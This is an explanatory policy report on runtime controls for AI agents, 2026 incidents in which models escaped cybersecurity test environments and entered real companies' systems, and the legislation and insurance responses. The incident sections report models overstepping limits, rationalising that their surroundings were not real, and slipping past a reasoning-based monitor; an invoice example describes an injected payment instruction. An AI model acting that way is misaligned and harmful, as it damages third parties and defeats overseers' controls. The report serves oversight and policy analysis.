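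The Acts' walking-pace limit took away most of the reason to own a car, which is enough to make the case against them. Many writers also blame the Acts for Britain's loss of an early lead in car making to France, Germany and the United States. Lindsey repeats this claim without trying to prove it, and other differences between the countries could also explain the loss.

The Acts came too early for cars, but not necessarily for traction engines. Parliament could have tied the rules to a vehicle's weight or stopping distance, or set a date to review them. The FAA's current launch rules similarly tie the need for a destruct system to the harm a rocket could cause.

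## Runtime controls on AI agents and who requires them now

A company that lets an AI agent pay its invoices can cap what the agent spends, have a person approve large payments, and stop the agent if something goes wrong. As of December 2026, no AI law in force in the European Union or the United States requires the company to do any of this. An EU law requires some AI systems to have logs, human oversight and a way to stop them, but the EU has postponed those duties until at least December 2027. American state laws deal mainly with the companies that develop the most powerful models.

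### The controls on an agent that pays invoices

In this invented example, a company receives 50 invoices each working day. Its agent reads them as they arrive by email, checks them against the company's orders and tells the bank to pay. On a typical day, 45 of the invoices are for less than $2,000 and average $600, and the other five are for $2,000 or more.

| Control | Setting for this agent | What it can stop | What it can miss |
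|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | It can pay listed suppliers but cannot add one or change bank details | Payments to strangers | A wrong payment to a listed supplier |
| Spending limit | $40,000 a day for payments that nobody has approved | A long run of mistaken payments | Errors that stay under the limit |
| Human approval | A person approves each payment of $2,000 or more | Large mistakes that the person notices | Mistakes approved out of habit |
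| Blocking monitor | Separate software checks each payment before it reaches the bank | Duplicates and unusual amounts | Errors that look normal |
| Log | A record of every action, which the agent cannot alter | Nothing by itself | Problems that nobody looks for |
| Stop command | Finance staff can cut off the agent's access to the bank | Further payments | Payments already sent |

Permissions are the simplest control because they do not depend on anyone judging whether an action is sensible. For example, an invoice might contain a request to pay into a new account, which the agent treats as an instruction. If the agent is not permitted to add accounts, the payment fails even if the agent tries to make it. But a person then has to do any work that the agent is not permitted to do.

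A spending limit caps the damage from a fault but doesn't detect the fault. If the agent paid every small invoice twice, the day's total would be $54,000 instead of $27,000. The limit would stop the agent after 66 payments, when it had paid 33 suppliers twice and overpaid them by a total of $19,800. The other 12 suppliers would have to wait for payment. A monitor that checked invoice numbers could block the first duplicate.

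Human approval works only if reviewers have the time and information to disagree. If only payments above $2,000 need approval, reviewers see five a day. At a threshold of $100, they might see nearly all 50 of the day's payments and start approving them unread, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a similar problem in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). During training, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

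The company can stop its agent by withdrawing the agent's access to the bank. The developer can shut down the underlying model, but that would stop every other customer's agents too, including any doing essential work.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform company. Anthropic then checked its own records and on 30 July reported three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August Meta confirmed a case, and in September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes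 the Gemini incident.

Several of these cases happened because an outside testing company, Irregular, had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the Meta case involved the same fault that Anthropic had already disclosed and was not a "sandbox escape" (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In the OpenAI case, by contrast, the models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

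A configuration mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked real companies. Anthropic at first considered its cases closer to operational failures, but in a fuller assessment in September it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they pursued the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

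The assessment also tested which controls would have helped. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, which is a matter of permissions. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. The filters in one of its coding products would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident because it relied on reasoning that wrongly indicated nothing real was at stake. A monitor that depends on an agent's account of its actions can therefore repeat the agent's mistake.

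These results come from the company that built both the models and the monitors, and it already knew what had happened when it ran the tests. For these exercises, the developers had also removed safeguards that released models have, so the incidents are weak evidence about how often an ordinary business agent would do something similar. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But in a simulated repeat of the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models still did so in about 30 per cent.

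Logs made it possible to reconstruct the incidents, but only after someone searched them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed a case from January 2026, which it found in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added a monitor that checks for attempts to leave a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskier tests to stronger isolation. It acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. OpenAI announced that it was strengthening containment, monitoring and access controls, according to CFO Dive.

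Anthropic also set conditions for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default they must run cybersecurity tests without internet access and check the isolation before every test. Each prompt must state the allowed targets and actions as instructions, not descriptions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because a model that finds it does have access may draw the wrong conclusion about everything else. Testers must also run a monitor that alerts a person and ends the test if the model goes beyond its limits.

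For these testers, runtime controls are now mandatory in practice, because the developer can refuse to give them its models. Ordinary customers who use models with safeguards, such as the company with the invoice agent, do not have to meet these conditions.

Anthropic has hired METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents independently. METR can see the records and interview staff, initially for eight weeks. But Anthropic chose the investigator and agreed the terms, which makes this weaker than an investigation by a public body with its own right to investigate.

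### Did the incidents move lawmakers?

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require a shutdown capability. In an August letter to Meta, published by Sen. Blunt Rochester's office (2026), a senator warned about companies using unreleased models internally with reduced safeguards. Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

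None of this had produced a law by the end of November. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing another kill switch bill and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on either proposal. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

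The incidents shared some features with earlier ones that led to laws. They happened repeatedly, involved well-known companies and were easy to imagine happening again. But nobody died, and the public saw little of the damage. The most obvious remedy was to isolate the tests properly, which the companies could do themselves. That remedy gives lawmakers no reason to require approval steps or spending limits for the agents that businesses use every day.

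The incidents probably affected the timing of the Lieu bill more than its content. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as posted on Lieu's website, has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement. Similarly, the SEC had proposed its order checks before the flash crash.

The bill might not cover the incidents that drew attention to it, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", such as simulated attacks meant to find weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began during such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as work in a "controlled environment", and a lawyer could argue that an environment open to the internet is not controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured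 testing", so the exclusion might still apply.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring runtime controls by law. The American measures either ask for something else or have not passed.

| Measure | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Logs, human oversight and a way to stop the system | Law, but not yet applicable |
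| California SB 53 | Published safety framework and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | Takes effect in 2027, audits from 2028 |
| California SB 1047 | Ability to shut a model down fully | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
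| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to stop a model and cut off users | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and federal emergency orders | Not passed |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically. Article 14 requires the system's maker to design it so that the people overseeing it can override its output and halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign competent people to oversee it and, in general, to keep the logs for at least six months.

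The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use. The listed uses include hiring, credit scoring and operating critical infrastructure, but not paying a company's invoices. A program that only ranks job applicants will therefore need a way to be stopped, while an agent that moves millions of dollars to suppliers may not. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to take steps such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but these duties do not require customers to add an approval step.

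The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the December 2027 date applies to the listed uses. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the full timetable).

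PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the EU delayed the rules so that the necessary standards and support measures would be ready first. The EU had not changed its mind about stopping AI systems. The Act calls for human oversight in general terms, and companies wanted to know what would satisfy an inspector. Parliament and the member governments adopted the delay in June, before OpenAI's disclosure, so the summer's incidents could not have affected it.

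### American states and the vetoed shutdown duty

California, New York and Illinois regulate large developers of advanced models but not most businesses that use agents. All three laws require developers to disclose information, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Only Illinois requires independent audits, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes.

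These laws can still influence runtime controls indirectly. If a developer promises in its published framework to run a monitor on its agents, an auditor can check whether the monitor exists. But the developer mostly decides what to promise, much as Knight Capital judged its own trading controls.

California nearly adopted a more direct requirement. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models maintain the ability to shut them down fully. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

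Critics also expected the cost threshold to become outdated. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that training a model of that size would cost about $155 million in 2024 but $31 million by 2029. A model trained with the same amount of computing could then fall outside the law because computing had become cheaper. SB 1047 let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027, but not lower the cost threshold. Critics added that compliance costs would favour large companies, and that fear of liability would discourage developers from sharing their models openly.

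Critics focused less on the shutdown duty than on these thresholds, but it failed with the rest of the bill. The laws that followed in the three states required developers to disclose their safety practices and largely let them choose which mechanisms to use.

### The federal kill switch bill

The AI Kill Switch Act would revive the shutdown duty nationally. A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, and suspend an account that posed a risk. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

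The bill also directs the department to consider milder steps, such as limiting a model's speed, disabling one capability or moving work to an earlier version. These steps could be important if hospitals or power companies came to depend on a model, because a sudden shutdown might do more harm than the fault itself. Unlike SB 1047, the bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

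The bill would cover only systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and only companies that offer those systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company with the invoice agent would have no duties under it. The bill would therefore ensure that someone could stop the model behind the agent, but it would not require the company to limit what the agent could spend.

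The bill's definition of losing control centres on a system that pursues a goal nobody intended, but in the tests Anthropic's models recklessly pursued the goal they had been given. Some of the bill's examples are broader, such as an AI system that disobeys its operator in a high-stakes setting, but it is unclear whether they would cover an agent that causes harm while carrying out its task.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November, so he will have more influence over the agenda when his party takes control of the House in January.

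### The government's informal power over releases

The US government can already influence which models companies release, even though no statute requires its approval. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their most powerful models before release. The department had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its announcement later disappeared from its website.

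In June the department went further and used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models with advanced hacking capabilities. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, cites the restrictions in support of the bill. Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of a new model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for voluntary access to models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

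Launch ranges have similar power, but they publish their requirements. AI developers have no comparable public list, and nothing published shows that the government has made any particular runtime control a condition of release. The government's intervention also concerned the models' capabilities rather than how customers would supervise them.

The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would formalize this power. The Commerce Department could suspend or restrict a model if it found an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the department would have to justify its order at a hearing if the developer requested one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes this as the only way any federal body could restrict an advanced model on those grounds, which might rule out using export controls for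 the same purpose.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that protect the public better, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed. If the original version passed, it could replace the states' audit and reporting rules without requiring runtime controls on any agent.

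### Standards that do not yet bind

The EU's high-risk rules depend on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but must then show that it meets those requirements. The draft standards address logging and human oversight, among other topics. They were late well before the EU postponed the rules.

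In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing AI agents, and the following month it started an initiative on agent standards. Its interests include how an agent proves its identity and how a service can check what the agent is authorised to do. Information about identity and authorisation would help a bank tell the invoice agent from an employee and apply different limits to it. Any resulting standards would be voluntary.

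Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is the guidance that most directly addresses the invoice agent. It recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data, deciding in advance which actions need human approval, and monitoring the agent once it is in use. The framework is voluntary and leaves the company to decide, for example, whether approval should start at $2,000 or $20,000, so an inspector could not tell from the framework alone whether the limit was too high.

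### Public and corporate buyers

In April 2025 the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for their own use of "high-impact" AI. These include testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a suitable fail-safe. This is one of the few American requirements that resemble a runtime control, but it covers only certain uses and allows waivers. It also binds only the agency, which would need to pass the requirement on to its supplier in a contract.

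A second budget office memo from April 2025, on contracting, covers matters such as the use of government data and dependence on a single supplier. Another, from December 2025, requires contract terms on the political neutrality of language models. Neither sets a standard stop command or spending limit for agents.

Brundage and colleagues go further, recommending that governments require independent audits of leading AI developers when buying from them, with the strictest terms in fields such as health and defence. They also recommend that governments require explicit insurance for AI risks. Neither recommendation is in force. An audit clause would cover only the supplier's practices unless it also included how the buying agency had set up its agent.

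Large companies can insist on controls when they buy agents, and many already send software suppliers security questionnaires or ask for an outside audit. But no common contract term for agents appears to have emerged. One buyer may want approval for every payment, while another may want the agent to work overnight unattended. A supplier can satisfy both by offering a control that customers can switch off. Carmakers had more influence over their electronics suppliers because they demanded evidence under the same standard.

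### Who could refuse an agent

Developers are the clearest gatekeepers so far. Anthropic has set conditions for testers and restricted an earlier model with strong hacking abilities to a small group of trusted organisations. It is also preparing further conditions for partners that use Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards. Developers have less reason to impose strict limits on ordinary business customers, who might move to a rival. Developers also cannot easily tell whether a payment is correct, because the orders and delivery records belong to the customer.

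Cloud hosts could require isolation, logs and a stop command before they run an agent. They can already suspend customers who break their terms, and they sell tools for limiting what agents can do. But selling these tools doesn't oblige customers to use them, and a strict host, like a strict broker, would risk losing business. A host's requirements also wouldn't cover agents that run on a company's own computers.

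Payment firms have a narrower role that suits the invoice agent better. A bank can limit daily transfers or require a second person's approval, whatever software sends the instruction, and business accounts often offer both. Card networks have begun to treat agents as a separate category. In April 2025 Mastercard announced a scheme that requires agents to register before they can pay, and in October Visa published a method for merchants to recognise approved agents. These conditions apply only to agents that use the schemes. An agent that enters an ordinary card number on a website may look like any other customer.

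App stores can refuse software before it reaches a phone. Since November 2025, Apple's rules have required apps to get the user's permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. This rule restricts data sharing but not an agent's other actions. Many business agents also run in a browser or on a server, where no app store reviews them.

Services that agents log in to can block them or require them to identify themselves. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising a shopping agent as a human user. Amazon has its own shopping tools, so it may have sued as much to keep out a competitor as for safety.

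A service may detect problems that no single company could find in its own logs. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, warns that personal agents connected by email, chat and shared documents create the conditions for a worm, a harmful program that spreads from one computer to the next. The company with the invoice agent would see only one odd message, but an email provider might see the same message reaching thousands of agents and could block it for all of them.

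## Insurers, courts and AI agents

A company can legally run its invoice agent without a spending limit, but an insurer could refuse to cover the company, and a court could find it negligent after a loss. Around 2021, cyber insurers began to turn away companies whose staff could log in from home with only a password. Insurers have not yet agreed on a similar requirement for AI agents, and some have started to exclude losses involving AI.

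### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can make a firm less careful, but Trout argues that it can still reduce harm if the insurer can change how the firm behaves and the firm had too little reason to take care before it bought cover.

A firm may take too little care because it could not pay for a disaster, because it expects a government bailout, because competitors would copy its safety research for free, or because its founders are overconfident. But customers can often switch to a safer supplier, so a firm whose accidents mostly hurt its own customers already has a reason to be careful. Trout therefore expects insurers to help most with rare disasters that harm outsiders. An agent that occasionally pays an invoice twice mainly harms the customer who uses it, so insurers have less to add.

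Insurers have sometimes changed their policyholders' behaviour considerably. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the results. Studies of pollution insurance are more mixed. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for large spills and leaks appears to have reduced harm. Trout finds that insurers do best when they specialise in one industry or when their policyholders own them, as Harvard's medical community owned its malpractice insurer.

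Sceptics think such successes are rare, and that most of what insurers do only offsets the carelessness that insurance creates. Trout discusses the objections of two law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. They point out that an insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose the client to a competitor, which can charge less because the risk has fallen. But even they accept that specialised insurers can be effective.

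### A firm that cannot pay for a disaster

The standard case for compulsory insurance concerns judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose a firm has $50 million in assets, and its AI agents have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm to other people. The expected harm is 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million a year. But the firm can lose only what it owns, so it expects to pay 0.01 × $50 million, or $0.5 million a year.

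A monitor that blocks dangerous actions would halve the risk. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, but it would save the firm only $250,000. If the monitor cost $1 million a year, the firm would lose money by installing it.

Now suppose the law requires the firm to buy a $200 million liability policy that pays claims before the firm does. An insurer that charged exactly the expected claim would set the premium at 0.01 × $200 million, or $2 million, and halve it if the firm installed the monitor.

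| | Expected yearly cost without the monitor | With the monitor | Most the firm would pay for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured firm | $0.5 million | $0.25 million | $0.25 million |
| Firm with the $200 million policy | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| Firm able to pay the full $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

With the policy, the $1 million monitor becomes worth buying for the firm. A $3 million monitor is still not worth buying for the firm, although it would prevent more harm than it costs. The policy and the firm's assets cover only $250 million of the $1 billion in harm, so victims or taxpayers would bear the other $750 million.

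The improvement also depends on the insurer noticing the monitor. If the premium stayed at $2 million either way, the monitor would again save the firm only $250,000. The policy could even make the firm less careful about smaller accidents. Without insurance, the firm would pay for a $30 million accident itself, but with the policy it would pay only its premium.

The firm has little reason to buy this policy voluntarily. The premium is four times what the firm would otherwise expect to pay, and a $1 billion claim would still bankrupt it. Trout therefore proposes that governments require a few leading AI developers to insure against specified catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement with a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the subsidiary would depend too much on the parent to act as a check.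 The proposal would not cover most businesses that use agents.

### How a second login step became a condition of cover

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents, because it also deals with fast-changing software. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, trace cyber insurance to a 2002 California law that made companies report breaches of personal data. Customers who learned of a breach could sue, and companies wanted cover for the legal costs. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would use their claims records to find out which precautions worked and offer discounts for them.

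For years cyber insurers demanded little security from their customers. In *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues (2023) describe how new insurers entered a profitable market, cut prices and offered broader cover, so even insurers that wanted better security could not insist on it.

That changed with ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. Claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. They also began to require multi-factor authentication (MFA), which makes users prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a code from a phone. A criminal who has stolen only the password cannot log in.

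Information Age's *Ransomware threatens cyberinsurers* reported in 2021 that companies buying cyber insurance would have to prove they used multi-factor authentication (MFA) and undergo detailed security audits. By that October, nearly all insurers required MFA for remote access to sensitive information or were about to, according to PropertyCasualty360's *For cyber insurance, it's MFA or the highway* (2021). This made MFA, already a well-established precaution, mandatory in practice for companies that needed cyber insurance. Many companies had no such insurance, though its use was growing. Information Age cites a US government analysis in which 47 per cent of insurance clients had cyber cover in 2020, up from 26 per cent in 2016.

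The losses hit many insurers at once, so a company that disliked the new demands could find few lenient insurers. *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place*, a study based on interviews and workshops with 96 professionals, found that the tougher market raised security standards but may have left some organisations unable to get useful cover.

### What the data show about MFA

MFA protects individual accounts very well. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts that showed suspicious activity. More than 99.99 per cent of accounts with MFA stayed secure during the study, and MFA reduced the risk of a takeover by about 99 per cent. Dedicated apps worked better than codes sent by text message. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes one of those apps.

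The effect on whole companies looks much smaller. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the company, which owns a large insurance broker, matched its clients' answers to security questionnaires with claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It scored each precaution as follows:

score = probability of an incident without the precaution ÷ probability with it

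A score above 1 means that companies with the precaution had fewer incidents. Requiring MFA for remote access, administrator accounts and the most sensitive data together scored 1.44, so companies that did this were about 31 per cent less likely to have an incident than companies that did not. MFA for remote access alone scored 1.25, MFA for administrator accounts 0.85 and MFA for sensitive data 0.84. Companies that use MFA for administrator accounts or sensitive data may differ in other ways, so the last two scores do not mean that MFA caused incidents.

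The Microsoft and Marsh McLennan findings are compatible, because MFA protects only the logins that use it. An attacker can still exploit a software flaw or an old account without MFA. If a third of incidents began with stolen passwords, for example, preventing nearly all of those would reduce the total by about a third.

Insurers had made MFA one of their main demands before they had such data. The highest score, 5.58, went to software that enforces secure settings across a company's systems. But 96 per cent of companies already used it, and the few that didn't may have had poor security in general. The study looked at each precaution in isolation, so it could not show whether the score reflected the software itself or companies' general security.

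Some companies also did just enough to satisfy their insurers. Scott Stransky, who ran the Marsh McLennan research centre behind the study, told Cybersecurity Dive that many use MFA only on some systems "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA". Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, from August 2025, reports that companies using MFA that resists phishing (messages that trick people into giving away their login details) were 9 per cent less likely to have a breach than companies using other MFA.

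An insurer that asked only whether an agent had an approval step could run into the same problem. A company could truthfully answer yes if it required approval for payments from one bank account, even if the agent could pay from another without approval.

It is unclear how many attacks the insurers' demands prevented. Some companies would have adopted MFA anyway, and MacColl and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the overall effect on ransomware remained to be seen. They considered insurance one of the few market pressures for better security, but too few organisations were insured for it to replace regulation.

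### Is cyber insurance an encouraging precedent?

Schwarcz, one of the sceptics Trout discusses, and Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, think it is not. Their paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), argues that cyber insurers never had good data, because companies did not have to report most attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which cannot show whether a company has set up a precaution correctly. More thorough checks might have driven clients to a competitor. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so companies that improved their security often paid no less.

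Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. An agent may order the wrong supplies or transfer money incorrectly without anyone outside the company finding out. Experts also agree less about which safeguards work. And because many companies depend on the same few AI models, a single fault could lead to claims from a large share of an insurer's clients.

They add that insurers can cut their costs without preventing any harm. After a cyberattack, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes discourage investigators from recording which precautions were in place, because victims could use the record in court. The same worry could lead companies to keep less detailed logs of what their agents do, which would weaken one of the basic runtime controls.

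Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have since improved. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers, instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. They have also agreed on basic requirements such as multi-factor authentication. Trout acknowledges that AI is changing just as quickly, but expects data on its risks to be easier to get than they were for nuclear power at first, because insurers can test a live AI system cheaply by attacking it.

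Insurers do not always need long accident records to estimate risk. According to a 1981 study cited by Trout, nuclear insurance premiums implied that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to price each client's precautions, but argues that crude pricing still helps. If the premium depends on how many agents a firm runs, a firm that doubles that number pays more and has to consider whether the extra risk is worthwhile. But the firm would pay the same with or without a stop command, so crude pricing gives it no reason to add one.

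Trout also points out that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, despite two major attacks, claims came to 32.4 per cent of premiums. This shows that insurers charged enough, but it doesn't show that their clients became safer. Losses jumped in 2020 and 2021. Schwarcz and Wolff take this as a sign that insurers understood little about ransomware, while Trout blames companies' hurried switch to remote work during the pandemic. Claims later fell relative to premiums, which fits Trout's explanation but could also reflect higher prices or the new security requirements.

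The spread of MFA suggests that insurers can make a precaution compulsory without setting accurate prices. They can refuse to cover clients who lack it, provided that those clients need cover and cannot easily get it elsewhere. This works better for precautions that are easy to specify, such as a spending limit, than for a monitor, whose value depends on what it detects.

### AI exclusions and specialist cover in 2026

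Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered many AI-related losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) compares it to the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

A similar process has begun for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (unrelated to the standards body ISO), which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create text, images or code, so the exclusion would apply to most current agents. *Insurer Interest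 in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

The exclusions would matter little to the company with the invoice agent, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, not mistaken payments. They would matter more to a company whose agent controls machinery.

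Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Their policies usually pay only after a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss using access the company deliberately gave it. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event, so the invoice agent's duplicate payments might not be covered.

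These responses have very different effects on a company's reasons to use runtime controls:

| Insurer's approach | Effect on a company without runtime controls |
|---|---|
| Covers AI without mentioning it | Keeps its cover |
| Clarifies the wording | Knows better what the policy covers, but need not change anything |
| Excludes AI | Bears its own losses, and controls do not restore the cover |
| Requires controls | Cannot get cover until it adds them |

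Only the last approach makes a control mandatory in practice. An exclusion can make a wealthy company more careful, because the company would have to pay for its own accidents, but it has little effect on a company that could not pay anyway.

Exclusions can also create demand for new policies with stricter conditions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Trout recounts that major construction projects then halted because bank loans often required terrorism cover. If lenders or customers insisted on cover for AI agents, a company could not accept an exclusion, and a specialist insurer would be in a strong position to set terms.

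Several specialists already sell AI cover. Claims Journal lists Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, which insure against risks such as a model performing worse than promised or producing false information. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with audits of agents against a standard it wrote, much as the Hartford company combined insurance with boiler inspection. Such an insurer has good reason to audit carefully if it pays the claims itself, but less reason if it passes most of the risk to others.

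Insurers have few claims to learn from so far. In October 2026 John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Insurers also often cannot tell which models a client uses or whether the controls it describes exist (CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*).

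Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They think fears that AI will be uninsurable are exaggerated, and expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. This is consistent with Abraham's doubts that insurers reduce harm, because an insurer can pay for accidents without making them rarer.

### Who is liable for what an agent does

Liability insurers have little to price unless someone can make their clients pay for harm. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance is therefore unlikely to make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others unless the law holds the companies liable.

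The European Union is about to make such claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Complex software could make even this hard to prove, so the directive lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. If a manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. This partly offsets the incentive to keep poor records, although a company can't disclose logs it never kept. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale, for example through a software update they control.

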